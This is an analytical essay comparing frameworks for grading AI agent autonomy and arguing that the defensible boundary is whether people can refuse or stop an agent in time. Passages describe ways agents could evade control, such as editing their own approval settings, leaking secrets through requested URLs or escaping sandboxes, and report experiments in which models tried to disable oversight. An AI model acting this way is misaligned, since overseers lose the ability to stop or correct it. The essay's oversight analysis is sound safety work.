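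Longer chains make this worse. If three agents in a row each pass on 80% of the questions that a person ought to answer, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) reach the person. The 80% is invented, but any losses will multiply in this way unless someone builds a direct route to the person. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes how agents in a chain may also compress the context or misinterpret permissions, and how it becomes harder to reconstruct who was responsible.

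Adding a person to the chain doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a "moral crumple zone", where human experts lack meaningful control over the outcome and are there mainly to take the blame. A doctor asked to approve step 40 without seeing the first 39 would be in that position.

An AI can also approve an agent's actions without being the user. Claude Code has had an auto mode since March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it as a way to start a large task and walk away. A separate model reviews actions and blocks those that go beyond the request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to result from hostile content the agent has read. If the review returns no verdict, the software denies the action. Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode by default, though Anthropic cautions that it doesn't guarantee safety.

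The reviewing model didn't make the request, so it isn't the user in Feng and colleagues' sense. The person who made it no longer approves most actions, which suggests L5. But they can write rules that force a prompt, which L4 requires, and can return to Manual mode. The model's review may catch more errors than a careless human approver would. An agent can therefore lose its human approver and still be checked, but the boundary between L4 and L5 depends only on the user's role.

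Feng and colleagues include AI users so that developers can predict how agents will work together. A system made up entirely of L1 agents would stall because each would wait for instructions, while one made up of L5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. Whether the user is human hardly matters for these predictions.

The definitions also let an assessor concerned with human oversight treat the chatbot and the medical agent as a single agent whose user is the person, since one agent may contain several models. The combined agent is at L5, which correctly describes the person's position. This works when one company runs the whole chain. When the medical agent belongs to another company and serves thousands of callers, its developer may not know whether there is a person at the other end.

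### Describing agents and making rules about them

Feng and colleagues write that they "aim to be descriptive rather than prescriptive" in their running example, so its five versions are sketches, not instructions for the best way to build each level. This answers some of the objections. An L3 agent with a takeover button doesn't violate the framework, and an agent that never asks but allows takeover is one they didn't sketch.

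It is less helpful once someone attaches consequences to the levels. The same essay is prescriptive when it lists "must-have controls" for each level and proposes autonomy certificates. An assessor who focused on the takeover button would place the agent that never asks at L2, and one who focused on its silence would place it at L5. In Liu and colleagues' risk scheme, the agent's other scores might narrow the gap, but two careful assessors could still impose very different obligations on the same product.

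A rule-maker can avoid this by naming the control channel instead of the level. "A person must approve every payment above $100" means the same thing whether the agent counts as L2 or L5, and it excludes approval by a chatbot. The $100 threshold is conventional, like a speed limit, but the requirement that a person can refuse is not.

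## The boundary at full autonomy

The top level of Feng and colleagues' scale begins when the user can no longer refuse individual actions. Mitchell and colleagues say full autonomy starts when a model writes and runs its own code, and they argue that nobody should develop such agents. They claim that risks to people grow along their whole scale as people give up control, and that at the last step, an agent free to write code could override human control.

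### Five patterns of code

The scale ranks programs by how much the model controls what they do. In a program that answers a shop's customers, the model at the lowest level drafts a reply and the program prints it. In a router, the model decides whether a message is a complaint or a question, and the program runs one of two procedures that a developer wrote. In a tool call, the model picks a tool, such as a refund function, and fills in the amount. A multi-step agent looks up the order, issues the refund and decides whether anything is left to do. A fully autonomous agent writes a new program, perhaps one that searches the order database for similar complaints, and runs it.

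| Level | What the model does | Code pattern | Who's in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Has no impact on program flow | `print_llm_output(llm_response)` | Human |
| Router | Determines basic program flow | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` | Human: how functions are done. System: when |
| Tool call | Determines how functions are executed | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` | Human: what functions are done. System: how |
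| Multi-step agent | Controls iteration and program continuation | `while should_continue(): execute_next_step()` | Human: what functions exist. System: which to do, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Creates and executes new code | `create_code(user_request); execute()` | System |

Mitchell and colleagues write that higher levels involve less input from the user and less code from the developer. One can decrease without the other, as in the calculator agent and the coding agent that needs its user's approval. The code patterns reflect only the developer's role, so "human" in the last column mostly means the developer. An earlier version of the table, in Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), names the developer in every row, including the top one, where the developer "defines high-level functions a system can do". The later table has only "System" in that row.

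The tool-call row is also inconsistent, because its code pattern lets the model choose the tool but its control entry leaves the choice of function to the human. If the model does choose, a multi-step agent clearly differs from a tool call only in that it repeats.

### How they judged fourteen values

To connect the levels with harm, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from sources such as industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified fourteen recurring values and judged how increasing autonomy affects each one. A risk is *inherent* if it comes from the underlying model and exists at every level. It is *amplified* if autonomy magnifies an existing weakness. A value is *countervailing* if more autonomy brings both risks and opportunities. Some values have two of these labels.

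| Coding | Values |
|---|---|
| Amplified | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Inherent and amplified | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Countervailing | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Inherent and countervailing | Equity, sustainability |

They therefore judge that nine of the fourteen get worse with autonomy. Privacy suffers because an agent with access to someone's phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details. Security suffers because an attacker who hijacks an agent gains access to the systems it is connected to. Safety worries them most because it includes loss of life, and they note that operations that seem safe individually can combine in harmful ways. Efficiency could improve or worsen, since an accurate agent saves time but an inaccurate one can leave a chain of errors that somebody has to trace.

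Mitchell and colleagues based their analysis on literature and product descriptions. They didn't run agents at different levels and count the harms, and they present their list as a starting point for ethical deliberation. Their codes also give only the direction of a change. An upward arrow could mean a slight rise at each level or a large jump at the last one, and the case against the last level in particular depends on a large jump there.

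An appendix describes each value at each of the five levels, but it doesn't always match the main text. The main text treats equity as countervailing and humanlikeness as worsening with autonomy, while the appendix reverses the two. The appendix also calls the output of a simple processor "completely predictable", although the main text treats inconsistency as a weakness that language models have at every level.

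Some of the appendix's entries describe severe risks below the top level. In multi-step agents, interaction risks are already "impossible to predict or prevent", and long chains of steps "make validation impossible". Taken literally, these entries are almost as strong a case against the fourth level as against the fifth. Yet Mitchell and colleagues think that semi-autonomous systems, which would include the fourth level, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

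### The inference, step by step

Their argument has roughly this structure:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. Developers control the code an agent can run at the first four levels, and lose that control at the fifth.
3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, which would make some of the worst harms possible.
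4. Fully autonomous agents have no clear benefit.
5. Nobody should develop a kind of system that has severe, foreseeable harms and no clear benefit.

It follows that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. The last premise is implicit in what they write.

If risk simply rises with each level, that alone doesn't set the highest level apart from the others. Suppose, with invented scores, that the five levels carry risks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If their benefits are 3, 5, 6, 6 and 6, the router and the tool call have the highest benefit minus risk. If their benefits are 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, the fully autonomous agent does. Someone who rejects the fifth level only because it is riskier than the fourth has the same reason to reject the fourth in favour of the third. The case against full autonomy in particular therefore depends on the claim that something different happens at the last step.

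Mitchell and colleagues make that claim most clearly when they discuss security. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can limit the damage, for example by blocking communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that its developers didn't foresee.

This is true of an agent with narrow tools, such as a calculator or a calendar lookup, but not of an agent with a command shell, which runs whatever commands it is given. The developer writes one function that passes the model's text to the shell, and that text can delete a folder, or write a program to a file and start it. The pattern is an ordinary tool call, so the agent ranks on the third level, or the fourth if it repeats. The developer controls which functions exist but has little idea what this one will do. The developer loses control over the code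 when a tool accepts a program as its input, which can happen at any level from the third up.

The developer also does not always lose control at the fifth level. A network block on communication with third parties stops a program from reaching an outside server, whether a person or a model wrote the program.

The next premise, that such an agent could override human control, requires more than the ability to write code. The program must be able to reach the controls and have permission to change them, and the model must write a program that does so. A developer can prevent the first two. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) cites some evidence about the third, from experiments by Meinke and colleagues in which leading models tried to disable oversight when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. The nudging limits what the result shows about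 ordinary use, but the result still makes relying on the model's restraint alone unwise.

Severe harm doesn't require new code either. Mitchell and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that could drain its user's bank account, which would take only one payment function and a large enough amount. They also describe an agent that watches a refrigerator and buys food without its owner's knowledge. A developer could build that as a multi-step agent with two tools.

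Whether full autonomy has a clear benefit depends on what the term covers. The appendix lists benefits at the fifth level, including complete automation of complex processes and possible breakthroughs on climate. Mitchell and colleagues also report that supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help us understand human intelligence, or that artificial general intelligence, which some expect to be fully autonomous, could help with climate change and hunger. They reply that even such a system should remain under some human control. This is a good reply, because a system's ability to design a better crop hardly depends on people being unable to stop it. The reply is much weaker if "fully autonomous" means "writes and runs code", since writing code is a large part of what makes many agents useful.

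The conclusion is also about development rather than use. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) makes the narrower claim that fully autonomous agents based on language models should not be *deployed* in complex real-world settings at this stage. Researchers who accept this claim could build such an agent and study it in a closed test environment. A ban on development would stop them too, even though the harms that Mitchell and colleagues describe mostly come from agents with access to real people's accounts, data and equipment.

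### Two definitions and four agents

Mitchell and colleagues define the top level in two ways. Their table requires only that the model "creates & executes new code", while their text describes fully autonomous agents as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". Hugging Face's earlier post is closer to the text because it refers to code "beyond constrained code options controlled by the developer".

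The difference matters for Hugging Face, which employs Mitchell and colleagues. They adapted their levels from the post that introduced smolagents, the company's library for building agents. Roucher (2026), in *smolagents 1.25.0*, says the library's main type of agent, CodeAgent, "writes its actions in code". The library can run that code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It also has a secure interpreter for code that runs on the developer's own machine, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

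According to Hugging Face's documentation, the same library offers a second type, ToolCallingAgent, which writes its actions as JSON, a structured text format. Each JSON action gives the name of a tool and its inputs. In Hugging Face's *Let's Create Our First Agent Using smolagents*, the example agent uses an image generation tool to draw a cat. Under the table, this agent is fully autonomous if it requests the picture with a line of Python, but one or two levels lower if it requests the same picture in JSON.

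Code gives the model more freedom because one program can combine or repeat tool calls. That is probably why the code agents took 30% fewer steps in the figures The Decoder reported. But being able to call an image tool five times instead of once is hardly a reason not to build an agent.

The two definitions also disagree about agents with much more serious tools:

| Agent | By the table | By the text | Can a person refuse an action? |
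|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code alone in a sandbox | Fully autonomous | Semi-autonomous, if the sandbox counts as a constraint | No |
| Writes code on a programmer's computer and asks before running it | Fully autonomous | Unclear: no limit on the code, but none runs without approval | Yes |
| Calls a command shell with no restrictions and no approval | Tool call or multi-step agent | Fully autonomous | No |
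| Sends payments through three fixed functions, with no approval | Multi-step agent | Semi-autonomous | No |

The second row describes Claude Code in Manual mode. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably not want to ban it. The agent with shell access should worry them more, but the table ranks it lower.

The definition in the text handles these cases better, but it depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. Nearly every agent has some constraint, if only the permissions of the computer account it uses. If any constraint counts, almost no agent is fully autonomous, and the prohibition applies to very little. If only constraints that the agent can't get around count, a fully autonomous agent is by definition one that can escape its limits. The case against building it is then very strong, but the main difficulty is finding out whether a given agent's constraints hold.

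Other writers define full autonomy differently from the table. Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey reports that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation", although a library for building agents that meet the table's criterion had been available for more than a year. Open-source maintainers tend to use "autonomous" to mean that no person is involved. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of AI policies in popular open-source projects, finds that a project may welcome contributions made with AI help while forbidding autonomous agents. The policy of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, addresses agents "operating without human oversight". Under such a rule, a contributor could still submit a change that a coding agent had entirely written and tested, provided the contributor took part.

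### Others who stop short of the top

Adewumi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different definition. They take three levels from a 1990 scheme by Zeigler, in which a system achieves the objectives it has been given, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They count a system as fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives and lacks "responsible human oversight". An agent that writes thousands of lines of code to complete an assigned task therefore isn't fully autonomous, but an unsupervised agent with a few fixed tools could be if it chose its own objectives. The top level of Reavis's scale for companies also begins where a system sets its own goals.

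This boundary is hard to observe because any agent that plans will set itself smaller goals to reach the one it was given. Feng and colleagues' research agent, for example, might decide to find out how wages changed in one industry. Whether that is part of the task or an objective of its own is a matter of interpretation.

Adewumi and colleagues offer twelve arguments. Some concern systems that choose their own goals, which might adopt a goal that harms humanity or allocate as much energy as possible to themselves. Others concern problems that can occur even with a chatbot that never acts by itself, including bias, job losses, and evidence that students who rely on AI think less critically. The paper also cites the OECD's count of AI incidents in the press, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 after February 2023. The count doesn't separate fully autonomous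 systems from others, and its rise, which followed the launch of ChatGPT, probably reflects more use and more press coverage as well as more harm.

Their best example supports a different boundary from the one they draw. They write that an autonomous weapon on the second level, which adapts but doesn't choose its objectives, would be enough to pose an existential threat without responsible human oversight. If so, the danger comes from the lack of oversight and doesn't require the ability to set goals. But they deliberately leave the form of oversight to developers and other stakeholders, so a company could call a monthly review of logs responsible oversight and stay on the permitted side.

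Adewumi and colleagues discuss researchers who favor full autonomy. Liu and colleagues advocated fully autonomous AI in 2023, and Riesen made a moral case in 2022 for fully autonomous weapons that "reliably adhere to the laws of war". Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws of war these are or how anyone could validate the reliability. Another view is that full autonomy can't happen, because a rational system wouldn't defeat its final goal by replacing it. Adewumi and colleagues side with the philosopher Totschnig, who treats the ability to reconsider one's goals as a mark of intelligence. The dispute over goals matters only if full autonomy means choosing one's own final goals, since an agent that nobody can stop may still be pursuing exactly the goal it was given.

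They also reject any time limit on their position because they think some of their arguments will always apply. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* opposes deployment "at this stage of development", so better agents could change its conclusion. The disagreement is about whether oversight compensates for current defects, which developers might fix, or protects something people would lose even to a flawless agent. Adewumi and colleagues hold the second view at least in part, since they think removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value.

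Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reject full autonomy, where a system performs all tasks without oversight or control, because the principal loses control. They say it could be acceptable only if the system's efficacy is wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited. Requiring all three conditions is strict, since a fully contained program that plays Go would still have to be aligned and limited.

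Containment that holds a weak agent may not hold a strong one, which is a reason to require limited capabilities as well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping from a "box", an environment meant to confine them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's conditions leave the top level nearly empty if "all tasks" means every task there is, because a system with significantly limited capabilities couldn't do them all. The exception makes sense only if "all tasks" means all the tasks in the system's own job.

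Feng and colleagues are more permissive. They warn that small errors can compound at L5 with nobody to correct them, but they would allow L5 in a closed environment or for work that user involvement makes worse, for example because the information is too complex for the user to understand.

That second exception is plausible but narrower than it seems. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 1,000 actions and makes 10 errors. A confused user who reviews them all blocks 6 of the errors and also 20 correct actions. If a wrongly blocked action does as much harm as an error, the review raises the total harm from 10 units to 24 (4 missed errors plus 20 blocked actions). Once an error does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a wrongly blocked action (20 ÷ 6), the review is worthwhile despite the confusion. So the exception supports removing approval where errors do little harm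 or users are very bad at spotting them, but not removing the off switch.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (June 2026), a direct reply to Mitchell and colleagues, accepts that agents could weaken accountability, help fraudsters, and collude or fail in cascades. It defends agents that work within a delegated scope, with authenticated credentials and a duty of loyalty to the people they act for. For the paper, the main question is whether such agents should be able to work across platforms or only inside each company's own.

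The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a delegated scope is a kind of predefined constraint. Mitchell and colleagues could call these agents semi-autonomous and have no objection in principle. The reply also cites progress and massive investment in agents, but investment shows only that companies expect to build them, not that they should. It is still unresolved whether an agent will stay within its scope when it has a reason and the means to leave it.

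### Which version of the line survives

Three candidates for the boundary have now come up: running new code, escaping containment, and leaving people without the power to refuse.

Code execution is a poor place to draw the boundary. When an agent starts writing its actions in Python, its user loses no control channel, and expected harm may hardly change, as with the picture of a cat. A developer who adds a shell to a tool-calling agent makes it far more dangerous, and able to do just as much damage as an agent at the top level, without changing its level. Other frameworks don't support this boundary either. Feng and colleagues, for example, let their research agent run code at all five of their levels. Still, a developer can usually tell whether a program runs code that the model wrote, and the criterion is a useful warning that testing the tools one by one won't cover everything the agent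 can do.

Containment is closer to what causes harm. A program that can't reach the internet can't empty a bank account, however badly it behaves. But containment usually comes in degrees. A developer can let an agent reach one website, ten, or all of them, and somebody has to choose how many is too many. A strict containment rule would also forbid any assistant that sends email, since it is designed to act outside the sandbox. The line may also move when the model improves, even if nobody changes the sandbox, because a more capable model might escape it.

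The best version of the boundary is the power to refuse. Mitchell and colleagues conclude by asking for access to an agent's environment, so that people can "say 'no'" when its autonomy takes it far from human values. Their historical example also fits this version better than the one about code. They write that in 1980 computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People compared the different warning systems and found the mistake. The computers hadn't written any new code. The danger was that someone might act on a false alarm, and people could prevent that by checking first.

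The power to refuse protects people only if they can use it in time. An off switch works only against harm that builds up slowly or can be undone. If the harm would be fast and irreversible, somebody has to be able to refuse before the agent acts. L5 is therefore acceptable for writing a report but not for launching a missile.

The other is that the agent must not be able to remove the power. Suppose a coding agent asks before it deletes files because a settings file requires it to, and the agent can edit that file. Its user can refuse a deletion today, but the agent could end that by changing one line, without writing a program. If the settings are stored where the agent has no access, the user's refusal holds whatever the agent writes. The boundary can't do without this part of containment. The controls have to be out of the agent's reach, even if much else is within it.

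So the defensible line lies between agents that people can refuse or stop in time and agents that they can't, including agents that could disable the means of stopping them. This line passes the control test by definition. Crossing it could greatly increase the harm, because every other safeguard can fail with nobody able to limit the result, though the increase would still be tiny for a program like the calculator agent. An outsider can partly check which side an agent is on by asking it to do something forbidden, pressing the stop switch, and trying to make it change its own settings. Even if the agent fails to break its controls, a more capable model might succeed, so the check needs repeating when the model changes.

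This line doesn't fall between the fourth and fifth levels of Mitchell and colleagues' scale. Many code-writing agents of 2026 could be on the permitted side, as long as they don't control their own sandboxes and approval rules. A tool-calling agent whose shell runs under the same account as the program that supervises it would be on the prohibited side, even though it is two levels below the one Mitchell and colleagues want to prohibit.

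## Whether one scale can hold several different things

A single autonomy level can leave out much of what makes an agent dangerous. In Mitchell and colleagues' table, an agent that writes a line of Python to request a picture of a cat ranks above an agent with unrestricted access to a command shell, because the ranking depends on who writes the code, not on what the tools can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead rate each agent separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and call the four ratings its "agentic profile".

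### Four ratings for one agent

Each rating informs a different decision. Autonomy determines how closely people should watch the agent, from periodic review at A.1 to continuous monitoring with a means of override at A.4. Efficacy determines how strict the safety measures should be. Goal complexity affects how hard it is to check the agent's work. Anyone can compare a summary with a human-written one, but there is no such benchmark for a long-term plan with competing aims. Generality helps show whether rules for one sector are enough.

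| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No ability in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the rest happen under direct oversight | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time | One goal, through a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
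| 3 | Does the majority of tasks; needs the principal's input for critical determinations | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal oversees it when those don't hold | Balances and sequences many subgoals | The majority of human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

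Efficacy is rated from E.0 to E.5, based on both how much an agent can change and what kind of environment it works in. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply the four ratings to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
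| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to begin each task and check the answer, and it affects the world only through people who read what it writes. Claude 3.5 with tools can carry out long sequences of actions, some directly on other software. A Waymo car drives without human control, though it may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases, and much of what it does on the road can't be undone.

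The profiles show differences that a single level hides. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 are both at A.3, although AlphaGo can only affect the outcome of a game and Claude can operate a browser. AlphaGo also ranks below ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity, even though Go is a very complex game, because the rating reflects the structure of the goal and AlphaGo's only goal is to win.

But four ratings don't always put systems in order. Claude 3.5 equals or exceeds both AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension. The Waymo car exceeds Claude on autonomy and efficacy, equals it on goal complexity and falls below it on generality, so neither ranks above the other overall. Three of the six pairs have no clear order. This accurately reflects how the systems differ, but a rule with a threshold needs an order, so somebody has to combine the ratings.

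An assessor can combine ratings from several areas into one rating in different ways. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) sets out levels for agents that help with laboratory research and assigns each agent its lowest level in any area. An agent at Level 3 in experiments but Level 2 in reasoning and forming hypotheses is at Level 2. An assessor could instead take the highest rating or add the ratings up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't combine their ratings, but applying these three methods to their profiles shows how much the result depends on the method.

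| System | Lowest rating | Highest rating | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 with tools | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Waymo | 2 | 4 | 14 |

Claude ranks above Waymo by the lowest rating, ties with it by the highest, and ranks below it by the sum. The lowest rating suits a claim about competence, because a scientist who relies on an agent for a whole study needs every part to work. The highest rating suits a judgement about risk, because one dangerous property may be enough to cause harm. The sum is hard to defend for either purpose, because adding the ratings treats one step of generality as equal to one step of efficacy.

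### Counting tasks

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel took their autonomy levels from the SAE driving scale, and the levels still depend partly on how many tasks the machine does. This works reasonably well for cars, because people agree that steering and controlling speed are separate tasks.

An office job has no standard list of tasks. Suppose an agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order and drafts a reply, and a person sends it. The agent does three of the four tasks, a majority. But if the developer splits sending into choosing the recipients, attaching documents, checking the tone and pressing the button, the agent does only three of seven, even though the work is divided between the agent and the person in the same way. To the extent that A.3 depends on a majority of tasks, the boundary between A.2 and A.3 is conventional, and an outsider would struggle to apply it consistently.

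The same boundary also has a firmer criterion. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time, while at A.3 the agent needs the principal only for critical determinations. This changes the oversight because the principal no longer supervises continuously, but what counts as critical is still a matter of judgement.

The adaptation omits one of the strongest boundaries in the driving scale, the requirement that an SAE level 4 car reach a safe stop by itself. At A.4, the principal oversees the system outside the conditions it can handle, which is closer to SAE level 3. An agent could therefore qualify for A.4 and still leave a company's records half moved if nobody stepped in.

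### One number for power in different environments

To rate efficacy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel first judge how much an agent can change in its environment. The agent may only observe, or its impact may be constrained (small, local and temporary), intermediate (substantial and lasting) or comprehensive (approaching full control). They then classify the environment as simulated, mediated (the agent affects the outside world only through people) or physical.

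| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Three different agents can therefore be at E.3: one that controls everything in a simulated city, one whose advice changes how a company's staff work, and one that opens and closes a single heavy door. Someone can restart the simulation after a disaster, but the door can crush a hand. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that agents confined to simulations may need only basic controls, while robots and other agents that reach the physical world need comprehensive safety measures. Someone who knows only that an agent is at E.3 can't tell which advice applies.

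For any agent that does more than observe, the matrix gives 1, 2 or 3 points for impact and adds 0, 1 or 2 for the environment. Moving from a simulation to a mediated environment therefore adds one point, the same as moving from constrained to intermediate impact. If each move to a more consequential environment added two points instead, the three agents at E.3 would score 3, 4 and 5. Their equal scores are conventional because they come from a choice of weights, not a measurement of harm.

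Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't claim that their matrix is a measurement, so it would be unfair to criticise it for failing as one. They write that the judgements apply only "ex ante and in the manner of heuristics", that the weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and that speed, scale and reversibility could be added. Given these limits, it would be a mistake for a regulator to adopt the matrix as a measurement.

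A more serious problem is that many software agents don't fit any of the three environments. A mediated environment requires a person to turn the agent's output into real effects, and a physical one involves tangible objects. An agent that moves money through a bank's software fits neither description, and it isn't in a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 mainly in a mediated environment but note that it can act more directly by calling other programs. An assessor rating a payment agent would have to choose between the mediated and physical rows, and the choice changes the rating by one level.

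They also mention an optional measure of impact called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is how far an agent's actions can influence what it later perceives. On a scale from 0 to 1, they call impact constrained below 0.33, intermediate from 0.33 to just under 0.67, and comprehensive from 0.67 upward. These cutoffs divide the scale into thirds, and nothing about an agent changes abruptly at either one.

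Even the score depends on which maximum is chosen. If an agent has eight actions that reliably lead to eight distinguishable outcomes, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Scaling this to between 0 and 1 requires dividing by a maximum, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify. With a maximum of 4 bits, the agent scores 0.75 and has a comprehensive impact. With 10 bits, it scores 0.3 and has a constrained one. Empowerment also doesn't measure how much the outcomes matter. A lamp controller with eight colours has 3 bits, while a system that can either launch a missile or not launch it has 1.

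Two lines in the matrix are firmer. An agent that can't change anything differs in kind from one that can, and a developer can usually tell them apart by listing the agent's tools. The list can mislead, though, because an agent that only reads web pages could still leak a secret by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The line between a simulation and the outside world also matters, provided the simulation is closed off from it.

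The lines on the other two dimensions are mostly matters of degree. GC.4 requires "many" subgoals and G.4 a majority of human cognitive domains, so both depend on how an assessor counts. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel try to connect goal complexity to computational complexity theory, but they associate GC.3 and GC.4 with the same class of problems, which doesn't help separate them. They also suggest using plan length as a proxy, judged against the time or steps people need for comparable tasks. That would be easier to measure, but somebody would still have to choose the cut-offs.

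An agent's profile can also change. Adding a tool can raise its efficacy, adding memory can raise its goal complexity, and building the agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can sharply raise its efficacy without any change to the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend regularly reassessing the profile for each deployment. They don't settle when a modified agent becomes a different agent, which anyone designing a system of certificates would have to decide.

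### Two splits from 2026

Two papers from 2026 keep separate ratings but use only two of them. *Separating Capability from Permission*, from ExxonMobil, describes how the company decides what its agents may do. An assessor grades the system's capability from C1 to C5, which sets a cap. The company then looks for a level at or below that cap where the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system needs a redesign.

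| Allowed level | What people do | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Call the agent for each task | Carry out one bounded task |
| A2, "instructions on" | Give instructions, decide and act | Recommend and analyse, but take no action |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervise | Carry out multi-step work with approval, reversible actions or other mitigation |
| A4, "mind on" | Set goals and constraints, handle exceptions | Do open-ended work, including irreversible actions, with no approval of single steps |
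| A5, "mind off" | Set policies | Make and carry out decisions within the policies |

The order of the first two levels is odd. An agent that deletes one file on command is at A1, while one that can only recommend which files to delete is at A2. The paper seems to rank A2 higher because advice can affect larger decisions. The boundary between A2 and A3 is clearer because at A3 the agent starts to act, so its mistakes become unwanted actions.

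The boundary between A3 and A4 is the best candidate for a principled one, because at A4 people stop supervising the steps and the agent may do things that nobody can undo. But A3 accepts approval, reversibility or mitigation, so a company could remove the approval step from an agent that takes irreversible actions and keep the agent at A3 by calling its other precautions "mitigation". The boundary between A4 and A5 is even less clear, because an instruction like "Resolve complaints, with refunds of up to $50" could be either a goal with a constraint or a policy.

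The evidence is two systems that ExxonMobil uses. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 work but runs at A3, because unsupervised repairs could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 work but runs at A2, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. These cases show that a company can use the levels to reach a decision and explain it. They also support separating capability from permission, since the first system could also run at A2 without a new capability rating. But the paper doesn't report how many errors either system made or what happened at other levels, so the cases can't show that risk changes where the boundaries between levels fall.

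ExxonMobil's paper acknowledges that perception shades into reasoning, which blurs the low end of the capability scale, and that another organisation might merge C1 and C2 or use a different number of levels.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* keeps Feng and colleagues' five levels as one axis and adds a second axis for what the agent can reach:

- **Agency L1.** It works only with the text it receives.
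- **Agency L2.** It has safe local tools, such as code in a sandbox.
- **Agency L3.** It can read outside sources but can't change them.
- **Agency L4.** It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts.
- **Agency L5.** It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

The line between L3 and L4 marks a change in kind, because the agent can now alter something outside its sandbox. The line between L4 and L5 depends on how hard an action is to undo, which is a matter of degree and varies with the setting. In one of the paper's examples, a public-sector organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. The paper places this agent at L4 because staff who receive the wrong document can correct the mistake, even though nobody can unsend the email. If the same tool sent documents to outside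 addresses, one error could permanently expose somebody's personal data.

At first an expert approved each email. The organisation dropped that step once errors were rare enough, and the agent now refers only low-confidence cases to a person. This is a sensible way to move along the autonomy axis, but the paper gives neither the error rate nor the threshold. It leaves empirical validation to future work.

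Two axes fit the earlier formula for expected harm better than one. Autonomy mostly affects u, the share of errors that nobody catches, and agency mostly affects s, the severity of each error. The paper draws curves connecting equally acceptable combinations of autonomy and agency, but gives no formula for them. If harm were the only concern, u × s would be constant along each curve. An organisation that removed the approver in the earlier example, who catches 80% of errors, would then need to make each error one-fifth as harmful to stay on the same curve, perhaps by letting the agent write drafts instead of final records. Shneiderman separated automation from human control for a similar reason.

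### Two agents on four scales

Agreement between frameworks was one of the five tests for a boundary, and two fairly ordinary agents show its limits. The first fixes software bugs that its user describes. It writes and runs code in a sandbox, then asks the user before merging the changes into the company's shared code. The second answers customers' emails in the background, using three fixed tools that read a message, look up an order and send a reply. It never asks for approval, but its user can read a log and switch it off.

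| Framework | Coding agent | Email agent | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Level 4, Expert (Level 2 also fits) | Level 5, Agent | Email agent |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agent, the fifth level | Multi-step agent, the fourth level, or tool call, the third | Coding agent |
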